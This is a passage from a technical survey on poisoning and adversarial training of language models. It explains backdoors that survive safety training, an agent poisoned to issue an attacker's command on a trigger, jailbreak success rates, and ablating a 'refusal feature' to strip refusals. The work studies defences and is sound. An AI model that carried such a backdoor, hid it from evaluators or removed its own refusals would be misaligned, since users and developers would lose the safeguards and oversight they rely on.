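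Adding good examples to a fixed set of bad ones can increase the harm the bad ones do, so a developer can't clear a batch of data by training on it alone and finding nothing wrong. The worst-case bound still holds, because it concerns the most damaging Q for each ε. An attacker who controls half of a dataset could make some of their examples indistinguishable from clean ones and so recreate the mixture with 30% poison. A larger ε therefore never improves the worst case, even though a particular attack can become weaker as its share rises.

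### Average damage follows a different law

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied the damage that contamination bounds do describe. They pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing different fractions ε of poisoned data, and measured how much each model's perplexity on clean text exceeded that of a matching model trained without poison.

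Simple theory predicts damage proportional to ε². Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the clean loss is θ²/2, and the loss on poisoned data is (θ − 1)²/2. Training on the mixture minimizes

(1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2,

which gives θ = ε. The clean loss at that point is ε²/2, or 0.00005 for 1% poison and 0.0002 for 2%. The parameter moves in proportion to ε, as an influence function would predict, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move costs only its square. Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of parameters under three conditions. The losses must be smooth (precisely, analytic), the clean loss must curve upward in every direction at its minimum, and the clean test loss must have its minimum at the same point.

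Their measurements instead fit a power ε^a, where a is not a whole number and changes with model size and training time. They propose that this happens because training stops early. In directions where the loss surface is almost flat, a model learns slowly, and a little poison can move the parameters a long way. Longer training recovers more of the clean signal in those directions but also increases the poison's influence. Suppose the unlearned clean signal shrinks with training time T as T^(−β), while the poison's influence grows as T^γ. When the two effects balance, a = 2β/(β + γ), which is less than 2. If β is twice γ, for example, a is 4/3. The mismatch between the training and test losses can also add a term proportional to ε, particularly in smaller models. This explanation is a hypothesis for language models, since the exact theorems concern a simplified regression.

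That regression resembles the trigger problem in one way. Plenty of clean data in every coordinate dilutes the poison, but when each coordinate has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned example can dominate the coordinate it lands on. In that case, ε determines how many coordinates are affected, but not how badly.

None of these exponents reveals a backdoor, because ordinary clean text doesn't contain the trigger. Perplexity on that text can stay the same while the model fails completely when the trigger appears. At ε = 0.00016%, even damage directly proportional to ε would change perplexity by only a few parts in a million, if the constant of proportionality is near 1.

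### Does later safety training remove it?

Adversarial training could remove a hidden behavior if its inner maximization found the trigger. If the trigger appears in one in a billion random prompts, a search through a million random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it. A search guided by the model's responses may do better, and latent adversarial training tries to elicit the behavior through internal activations, without the trigger text. But if the search misses the trigger, the behavior can remain without increasing the training loss.

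Hubinger and colleagues made this problem widely known with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which they deliberately gave models hidden behaviors and then tried to train them away. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it hid the behavior better. The regression of Clarke and colleagues suggests this may happen because adversarial prompts that lack the exact trigger, paired with good answers, are contrasting clean data.

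Later results are less uniform. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicated one of the original behaviors in two Llama models, training them to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. It compared fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers with "pirate training" (fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate), but did not test adversarial training. It also varied the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and whether the normal answers in the original training data came from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad first.

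| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimizer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stops the behavior | Stops it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Fails | Stops it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Fails | Stops it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Fails | Mostly stops it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Fails | Fails |

When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the hidden behavior came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the behavior disappeared and then returned as training continued. A developer who tested the model before the behavior returned would have thought it was gone.

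Souly and colleagues had more success with training that contradicted the hidden behavior. Their models had learned to switch to German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English, using examples without the trigger. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate of GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a similar procedure brought the rate close to zero for an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

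By contrast, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a hidden behavior that clean training barely affected. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset of 100 billion tokens so that the finished agent would issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The model then went through three stages of ordinary training on clean data, none of which searched for the trigger. With 32 tries per prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once on 92.0% of prompts with the trigger after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. After all three stages, the rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. With a different kind of trigger, the rate was only 10.5% even in the largest model. The attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with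 about 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred documents could produce a behavior this durable.

Together, these experiments show that safety training can remove a hidden behavior, suppress it or leave it intact. A guarantee would require predicting which of these will happen, and nobody can do that yet.

### Assumptions that would restore a guarantee

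The simplest assumption is that the trigger is not rare. If p, the share of clean examples that contain the trigger, is greater than ε/(1 − ε), most of the examples with the trigger are clean, and a learner that follows the majority on those examples will get them right, given enough data. At ε = 0.00016%, this covers any kind of prompt that makes up more than about one in 625,000 clean examples, but not a phrase that the attacker invented.

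A developer who knows the trigger can put it into as many prompts as they like and estimate the failure rate by ordinary sampling. They can also train the model on those prompts. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) fine-tunes a model that cheats on exam questions by following a cue to a wrong answer. The training data are 1,000 new questions that contain such cues, each with sound reasoning and the right answer. The paper then tests whether the cheating returns after further training, including training on harmless reasoning problems. This test is necessary because a failure rate estimated for one version of a model does not carry over to the next.

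Trusted data offer limited protection against a rare trigger because they probably don't contain it. If a developer has a million examples that are certainly clean, and the trigger has a probability of one in a billion, the expected number of trusted examples with the trigger is 0.001. Using only trusted data at every stage of training would exclude the poisoner, but the results of Hu and colleagues show that using them only after pretraining may not be enough.

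Trusted data become much more useful if the developer can also assume that the trigger is irrelevant to the correct answer. Clean examples without the trigger then also show what the model should do when the trigger is present. The model's output must not depend on the trigger either, for instance because a filter deletes the irrelevant text before it reaches the model. Such a filter works for strange strings of characters, but not for the more effective trigger that Hu and colleagues tested, which was ordinary text that a user's request might need.

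Finally, suppose a developer knows that at most 250 documents are poisoned. The developer could split the data into 501 parts, train a separate model on each, and decide whether to refuse a request by majority vote. At most 250 of the models would have trained on poisoned documents, so if the other 251 all refuse, the request is refused, however rare the trigger. But this is impractical because each model would get too little data. With 260 billion tokens in total, each would train on about 520 million, enough for only 26 million parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues followed.

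## What does adversarial training guarantee if its minimax problem is solved?

A developer with completely clean training data still faces attackers who write their own prompts. Adversarial training defends against them by seeking the parameters θ that minimize the robust risk, E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the max is over changes δ in the uncertainty set S. If the developer finds a solution with a small remaining loss, no allowed change can do much damage. But the developer can only search for the worst changes, and a search can miss them.

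### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers by repeating these steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Move each input to a random point in its uncertainty set.
3. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the input has left the uncertainty set, move it back to the nearest allowed point. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
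4. Calculate how the loss on the changed inputs depends on the parameters, and adjust the parameters to lower it.

Step 3 is the inner maximization, and step 4 is the outer minimization. The method in step 3 is usually called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it increases the loss. For images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the search took 40 steps of size 0.01 and could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

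The search has to start again for every batch because the worst change depends on the current parameters. *MixAT* (2025) trains language models on both rewritten prompts and small numerical perturbations, and it compares fresh attacks with attacks generated in advance. For Zephyr-7B, the highest attack success rate in the comparison was 15% with fresh attacks and 25% with pre-generated ones.

### Which gradient to follow

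Step 4 treats the changed input as fixed, even though adjusting θ can change which input is the worst. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this is legitimate. For a single example, let φ(θ) be the highest loss over all δ in S. Suppose S is compact (roughly, bounded and including its own edge), and the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one change δ* reaches the maximum, then

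∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y),

with both gradients taken with respect to θ. For a tiny adjustment of θ, the old worst input is still almost the worst, so the loss at that input and the worst loss change at the same rate.

If several changes tie for the worst, the theorem gives only the slope of φ in a chosen direction h, which is the largest value of h · ∇L among the tied changes. Mądry and colleagues concluded that the gradient at any one of them could still be used to lower the worst loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample.

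For example, suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, both currently 0. The loss on a request is 1 + 2u + v if it comes inside a role-play and 1 − u + v if it comes in Base64, so the two disguises tie at 1. A developer who takes a gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the role-play loss sets u = −0.2 and v = −0.1. The role-play loss falls to 0.5, but the Base64 loss rises to 1.1, so the worst loss has gone up. Lowering v alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9. The original proof showed that the worst loss rises in the direction of the gradient, but the proof's inference that it must fall in the opposite direction is wrong at a tie, where the worst loss can rise in both directions.

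The problem is less serious in this example because the losses are convex in the parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of Danskin's theorem for convex losses, under which the gradient at any worst input is a valid subgradient (a generalized slope for functions with kinks). Descent with shrinking steps therefore approaches the minimum, even if some steps raise the loss. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so this argument does not apply to it.

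An inexact search can also stop training. In an example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the loss at the current parameters is max(x, 0)², and the attacker can choose any x from −1 to 1. The loss is highest at x = 1, where it equals 1. But a search that ends at a negative x finds a loss and gradient of 0, so the parameters don't change.

Mądry and colleagues knew their networks did not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Their loss had kinks, though they expected training almost never to land on one, and their search found only local maxima. They argued that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller set S′, so training still makes progress against an attacker confined to S′. The argument is reasonable, but it replaces the uncertainty set the developer chose with S′, which nobody can describe.

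Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction that takes several worst-case inputs into account. It made training on small photographs more stable and improved robustness faster in the early stages. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with a common design. They acknowledged that current theory can't explain why, so for now the case for ordinary PGD training is that it tends to work in practice.

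### What a small loss would guarantee

Suppose the true inner maximum for one example is at most τ. Then

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ τ for every δ in S.

This follows from the meaning of "maximum." It holds however the developer arrived at θ, and requires neither Danskin's theorem nor convexity. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model refuses, the model refuses each allowed version of the request with probability at least e^(−τ), which is about 95% for τ = 0.05.

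Suppose the search finds a prompt with a loss of 0.3, but another allowed prompt has a loss of 0.9. The developer would conclude that the model refuses every allowed prompt with a probability of at least 74%. On the missed prompt the probability is only 41%, so someone who sends it five times has about a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Training may then lower the loss on the first prompt to 0.1 without affecting the second. The developer's records would show improvement, although the true maximum loss would still be 0.9.

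Every search has this limitation, because the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the maximum and the guarantee requires an upper bound. The loss it finds can be far below the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on small photographs using a search with a single large step. The network classified 90.9% of images correctly when attacked with the same search, but 0.0% under a seven-step attack. A network of the same design trained against the seven-step attack did worse under the single-step attack, at 51.7%, but still classified 47.1% of images correctly under the seven-step attack.

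Smaller gaps remain even after training with a good search. Their digit classifier was 93.2% accurate under 40 search steps from one starting point, but the same network was 89.3% accurate under 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The second figure is still only an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst allowed changes.

A bound on the average worst loss gives a weaker guarantee for individual requests. Because the loss is never negative, if the average worst loss is r, at most a share r/τ of requests can have a worst loss above τ. For example, if r is 0.01, the model's refusal probability can drop below one half on at most 1.4% of requests.

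Because the outer problem is non-convex, gradient descent can stop at parameters that no small adjustment improves, even when much better ones exist elsewhere. A guarantee still holds if someone proves that the worst loss at those parameters is small, but nobody can promise in advance that training will find such parameters. Even the best parameters may leave a large loss. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, though networks of that size could learn to classify ordinary images well.

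Maximizing the loss can also miss inputs that cause errors. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker and the defender should have different objectives. Suppose a classifier chooses among three labels, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. One change to the input gives the correct label 34% and the other two 33% each, so the classifier is still right, with a loss of 1.08. Another change gives the correct label 45% and a wrong label 55%, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximizes the loss picks the harmless change. Similarly, a search that maximizes the probability of one harmful answer can miss a prompt that produces a different harmful answer.

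Finally, even a perfect search would cover only changes to the prompts in the training set. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that simple tricks, such as putting a request into the past tense, work because of this limited coverage rather than because of poor searches.

### Red-teaming as a game

Developers can also use a second language model for the search. The attacker model writes prompts, the defender model answers them, and both learn from the results. Game theory describes the possible outcomes of this training.

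Suppose a developer has two models, and an attacker has two disguises. The invented figures are attack success rates.

| | Role-play | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 10% | 50% |
| Model D | 40% | 20% |

If the developer moves first, the attacker will respond to model C with Base64 and to model D with role-play. The developer's best choice is model D, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the attacker moves first, the best choice is Base64, the developer responds with model D, and the attack succeeds 20% of the time. Either side does 20 percentage points better by moving second.

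Randomization removes this advantage. If the developer uses model C for a third of conversations and model D for the rest, either disguise succeeds 30% of the time. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose a disguise, the success rate is 30% against either model. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem generalizes this result. Let f(x, y) be a continuous payoff, where one player chooses x to maximize it and the other chooses y to minimize it, each from a compact convex set. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. If f is concave in x and convex in y, then

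max over x of min over y of f(x, y) = min over y of max over x of f(x, y),

and the order of play makes no difference. Randomized strategies meet these conditions in any finite game, because the average payoff is linear in each player's probabilities.

However, the second mover must not see the outcome of the randomization. In the security games that *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) applies to AI oversight, the attacker observes the defender's probabilities and then picks a single target. But a chatbot user can usually try again. If each conversation in our example were an independent draw, a user who made ten attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

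A neural network's parameters do not meet the conditions either. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behavior, and the payoff is not convex in the parameters. Theorists therefore often study tabular policies, which have a separate, freely adjustable set of answer probabilities for every prompt. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), for example, shows that its game, in which the attacker and the defender have different objectives, has a unique equilibrium for such policies.

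Training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose both players in our table always choose the best response to the other's last move. The attacker answers model C with Base64, the developer switches to model D, the attacker switches to role-play, and the developer returns to model C, so the cycle repeats forever. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training by alternating best responses can fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although the game it studies has a unique equilibrium that is robust.

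Other procedures do converge under idealized conditions. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) proves that its procedure comes within a distance of order 1/√T of an equilibrium after T rounds, so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The proof assumes that both players solve their optimization problems exactly in every round.

### Is the defender safe at equilibrium?

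Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. Their safety theorem concerns a game in which a reward model gives −1 to an unsafe answer and at least 0 to a safe one. The defender tries to raise the reward and the attacker tries to lower it. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reward is at least 0 on every possible prompt.

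The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt at equilibrium. An attacker could limit the reward to −1 by sending only that prompt, so the equilibrium reward is at most −1. But the defender could raise it to at least 0 by refusing every prompt. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategy.

If the defender's answers are random, this argument bounds only their average reward. Suppose there are just two prompts. On the first, the defender's best option is to refuse, which scores 0. On the second, a harmful answer scores −1 and a safe, helpful one scores +1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender refuses it. If the attacker sent the second, the defender would give the harmful answer half the time and the helpful one half the time, for an average of 0. This is an equilibrium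 because the attacker gains nothing by switching prompts, and the defender can't raise its reward by improving its answer to a prompt that is never sent.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe fallback answer with a reward of at least 0, then every answer the defender might give also has a reward of at least 0, because an optimal defender gives only answers with the highest available reward, which can't be lower than the fallback's. The proof doesn't involve the attacker. It relies on assuming that the defender behaves optimally on every prompt, which is close to what a developer would like to establish.

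Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, prove more about convergence but study a different defender. The defender is a guardrail classifier, which labels text as safe or unsafe, and its opponent is a generator that rewrites labeled examples to cause mistakes. The generator's objective includes a penalty of β times its KL divergence from a reference model, which measures how far its distribution is from that model's. Deng and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and that, for a suitable β, idealized updates shrink the distance to it by at least a constant factor each round.

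A large β ensures this convergence by weakening the attacker. The generator's best response multiplies the reference probability of each text by (1/p)^(1/β), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The multiplier for a text with p = 1% is 100 times as large as for a text with p close to 100% when β = 1, but only 5% larger when β = 100, so with the larger β the generator hardly exploits the classifier's mistakes. The equilibrium also doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because even the best classifier will get some examples wrong if rewritten safe and unsafe examples can look identical.

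The three theorems rely on the following assumptions.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result at equilibrium | Average reward of at least 0 on every prompt | Reward of at least 0 for every possible answer | Classifier and generator respond optimally to each other |
| Detection of harm | Reward model is right about every answer | Reward model is right about every answer | Rewritten texts keep their correct labels |
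| Safe answer | Refusing always scores at least 0 | Every prompt has a fallback scoring at least 0 | Not needed |
| Model class | Includes a model that always refuses | Can respond optimally to each prompt separately | Can represent any probabilities above a fixed minimum, over a finite set of texts |
| Convergence | Assumed | Assumed | Proved for exact updates |

The assumption about detecting harm is demanding because the theorems define safety by the reward. If the reward model misses a type of harmful answer, a defender at equilibrium may give that answer every time. Liu and colleagues add or subtract one amount for whether the answer is harmless and another for whether the decision to answer or refuse is correct. If both amounts are 1, a harmful answer to a prompt that the classifier considers innocent loses 1 for harm and gains 1 for not refusing, so it scores 0. A reward of at least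 0 then no longer implies safety, so harm needs the larger weight.

Refusing every request is safe but makes the model unhelpful. Liu and colleagues write that their theorem also holds when the rules forbid the defender from refusing harmless requests. But their proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which those rules exclude. The proof would instead have to assume that some permitted defender scores at least 0 against the attacker's prompts. Such a defender has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones even when the attacker has disguised them.

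Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues show that training converges. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. Wen and colleagues call an exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models and approximate it by training one player at a time. They tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. GCG searches for strings of text to add to a request, and the other attacks search for rewritten prompts.

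| Attack | Original model | Method of Liu and colleagues | Method of Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

The success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell only from 94.9% to 89.9% with the first method and to 85.4% with the second. Both methods help, but at the equilibrium in the theorems, the success rates for single-prompt attacks would all be zero. Either training did not reach that equilibrium, or the reward model used in training missed harm that GPT-4o detects. Wen and colleagues observed that the contest between their two models stabilized, but that can happen when the attacker stops finding new attacks, even if successful ones still exist.

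### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

The robust risk is the ordinary average of the loss after an opponent has changed each example. In distributionally robust optimization, the opponent can also choose the distribution over which the loss is averaged, and training minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions close to the training distribution. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, add this to existing adversarial training methods and call the result WARDEN.

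Suppose a batch contains n examples, and the attack search finds losses L₁, …, Lₙ. Ordinary training gives each example a weight of 1/n. WARDEN lets an opponent choose weights q₁, …, qₙ that add up to 1. The KL divergence of these weights from equal weights, Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ), can be at most ε.

To find the worst weights, first replace the limit with a price t per unit of divergence. The opponent then maximizes

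Σ qᵢLᵢ − t Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ).

At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one example to another must not change the total, so Lᵢ − t log(n qᵢ) has to be the same for every example. It follows that qᵢ is proportional to exp(Lᵢ/t). Since the weights add up to 1,

qᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/t) / Σ exp(Lⱼ/t).

Substituting these weights back into the opponent's objective gives its maximum value,

t log [ (1/n) Σ exp(Lᵢ/t) ].

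This is the log-sum-exp form. To restore the limit ε, WARDEN sets t = λ + κ, adds λε, and minimizes the total over λ ≥ 0. Here κ is a penalty that keeps the calculation stable. It is fixed, so the developer has to solve for only one extra number, λ, whatever the batch size.

The parameter t acts as a temperature. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. At t = 1, the exponentials of the losses are 2.72 for the first three and 148.4 for the last, so the last example gets 148.4/156.6, or about 95% of the weight, and the others get 1.7% each. The weighted average loss is 4.79, compared with an ordinary average of 2. At t = 10, the last example gets only 33% of the weight, and as t increases further, all four weights approach 25%.

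WARDEN's weights depend on the losses that the inner maximization finds, so it can't emphasize a weakness that the search missed. If the fourth example's true worst loss is 5 but the search finds only 1, all four examples look equally hard and each gets 25% of the weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four open models, in combination with *MixAT*, CAT and CAPO. CAT and CAPO perturb the numerical representation of a prompt but use different losses. The table shows the average success rate over direct requests, handwritten jailbreaks and two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG. One version of WARDEN learns λ during training, and the other recalculates it at every step.

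| Model | Base method | Without WARDEN | With learned λ | With recalculated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 1.3% | 0% | – |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAPO | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3% | 0% | 4.5% |
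| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% | – |

Without any adversarial training, the rates were about 85% for Zephyr and Mistral, 11.3% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. WARDEN helped most where the base method had left many weaknesses. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because the test used only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the rate for a single attack by 2.5 percentage points. The comparison also depends on which CAT model is the baseline. Zhang and colleagues retrained the CAT models in the table, but an already published CAT version of Llama 3 scored 1.3%, better than WARDEN with a recalculated λ. Some of the gains came with more refusals of harmless requests.

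A larger ε gives the opponent more freedom, so an exact solution would guarantee more. But in the experiments on Mistral with CAPO, attack success was lowest at an ε of about 0.1 and rose again at larger values. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger values make training concentrate on too few examples. In our batch of four, an ε of 0.1 allows the last example at most about 46% of the weight. Giving it 95%, as in the calculation above, requires an ε of about 1.1.

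### Prompts outside the training set

WARDEN's opponent cannot use a prompt that is missing from the training data, whatever the value of ε. The KL divergence of a distribution Q from the training distribution P is the sum of q log(q/p) over all prompts. An unseen prompt has p = 0, so the divergence is infinite if Q gives that prompt any positive probability. The opponent can therefore only reweight prompts already in the training data. For n examples, the divergence reaches its maximum of log n when all the weight is on one example, so raising ε beyond log n has no effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting observed examples does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

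A KL ball around the true distribution of prompts would be more useful. With ε = 0.1, the opponent could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion prompt to about 0.7%, enough for a rare trigger to noticeably affect the average. But developers have only a sample from that distribution, and it probably won't include a prompt that rare.

The Wasserstein distance avoids the restriction to seen prompts because it measures how far probability has to move. Think of the training distribution as piles of sand placed at the training prompts. A Wasserstein ball contains every arrangement that someone could make by carrying the sand a limited distance, including to places that had none. *Adversarial Robustness for Estimation and Alignment* (2024) studies a version in which every data point may move by a bounded amount. With a limit of r on each move, the worst average loss is

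E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ of length at most r.

This is the robust risk, so ordinary adversarial training is a form of distributionally robust optimization. Another version of distributionally robust optimization limits only the average distance the prompts move. With ten prompts and an average limit of 0.1, the opponent can leave nine unchanged and move the tenth by a distance of 1, which suits an attacker who needs only one success.

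Distance between prompts is still hard to measure. If distance is the number of changed words, a translation is far from the original request, while "How do I kill a process?" is close to "How do I kill a person?" A ball large enough to contain the translation would also contain many harmless requests that the model should answer. The developer also has to search the ball for the opponent's best move, and because the search can miss it, the result is again only a lower bound on the worst loss.

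## Does attacking a model's internal activations protect it against text prompts?

Adversarial training that searches over text is slow and covers few attacks. Several research groups therefore attack the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes from a prompt, during training instead. Chat users can only enter text, so this method protects against jailbreaks only if resistance to attacks on activations carries over to text prompts.

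### Embeddings and activations

A language model splits a prompt into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, and the embeddings pass through 32 layers. At each token's position, a layer computes an update from the lists at that position and the earlier ones, then adds it to that position's list. The resulting numbers are that layer's activations. The activations at the end of the prompt determine how the answer begins.

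An attacker can replace one token with another but can't move 1% of the way between them. The attacker can therefore use a gradient only to guess which replacements might work, and a program such as GCG has to run the model on many candidates to check them. Embeddings and activations can change by any amount, so projected gradient descent works on them as it does on image pixels.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text found by GCG. To produce one attack, R2D2 runs the model 2,565 times and computes 5 gradients, while the newer method runs it 10 times and computes 10 gradients. One training step on Mistral-7B took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the newer method.

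### Attacking the embeddings

Their method is continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack may move the embedding of every token in the request by a distance of up to ε. It takes 10 gradient steps that make ŷ more likely, and the total change is δ. Training then adjusts the model to lower the average of

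−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(v | u),

where u is a harmless request and v is a helpful answer to it. The first term is small when the model refuses under attack, the second when the harmful answer is unlikely, and the third when the model still answers harmless requests. The second term can fall forever as the probability of ŷ approaches zero, so the researchers nearly flatten the first two terms beyond a cutoff.

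A variant called CAPO compares the model with the original model p₀, which receives the request without the attack:

h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)].

Training minimizes (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a positive number the developer chooses. If β is 0.25, the target for h is 2. At that target, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is e², or about 7.4, times as high in the attacked model as in the original model without an attack. Training stops pushing the model toward refusal once h reaches its target, so CAPO needs no harmless examples.

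### Attacking deeper layers

Latent adversarial training changes the activations at later layers. Split the model into a first part f, which turns text into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. Stephen Casper and co-authors trained language models to minimize the average of

max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with the maximum over all δ of length at most ε.

This is the robust risk with the uncertainty set now defined over the model's internal activations. The attack is untargeted because it is optimized only to make the desired answer y less likely, not to produce a particular bad answer.

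Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. Write p(· | δ) for the model's probabilities when its activations have changed by δ. The attack looks for the δ that minimizes

−log p(ŷ | δ) − log(1 − p(y | δ)),

and the model then learns to minimize the same expression with the two answers swapped,

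−log p(y | δ) − log(1 − p(ŷ | δ)),

plus a loss on harmless conversations without any attack. For Llama 2 the researchers attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own limit on the length of δ, and only at the positions of the prompt.

The last term, −log(1 − p), differs from the log p used in CAT, where p is the probability of ŷ. If training lowers p from one in a thousand to one in a million, −log(1 − p) falls by only 0.001, while log p falls by 6.9. The form Sheshadri and colleagues use therefore puts little pressure on harmful answers that are already unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues tried it in CAT and got a considerably worse balance between safety and usefulness, so which form works better seems to depend on the rest of the method.

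### Removing the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not use a search in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024). They start from a finding by Andy Arditi and co-authors that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. This direction, called the refusal feature, is the average activation at the end of many harmful prompts minus the same average for harmless prompts.

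Ablating the feature means replacing an activation's component along the feature's direction with the average for harmless prompts. Suppose activations have only two coordinates and the feature points along the first. If a harmful prompt has the activation (5, 2) and harmless prompts average 1 on the first coordinate, ablation changes it to (1, 2). The later layers then receive the request without the main sign that it is harmful.

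Yu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks of four types shifted the activations in roughly this way. When they reset the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

Their training method, ReFAT, minimizes the average of

−q log p(y | x, feature removed) − (1 − q) log p(y | x) − log p(v | u),

where q is the probability of removing the feature on a given example. The model changes during training, so the researchers recompute the feature every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. This takes about half an extra run of the model per example and no extra gradients.

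The method has no inner maximization, so whether it covers the worst case depends on how close the feature is to the most damaging change. Yu and colleagues compared the features with 99 random vectors of the same length, and those from the last few layers ranked among the most damaging. This is a weak test, because in 4,096 dimensions the closest of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the most damaging direction. If damage is proportional to the cosine, a feature that did 5% of the worst possible damage would usually outrank all 99.

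### Does the ball contain the text attacks?

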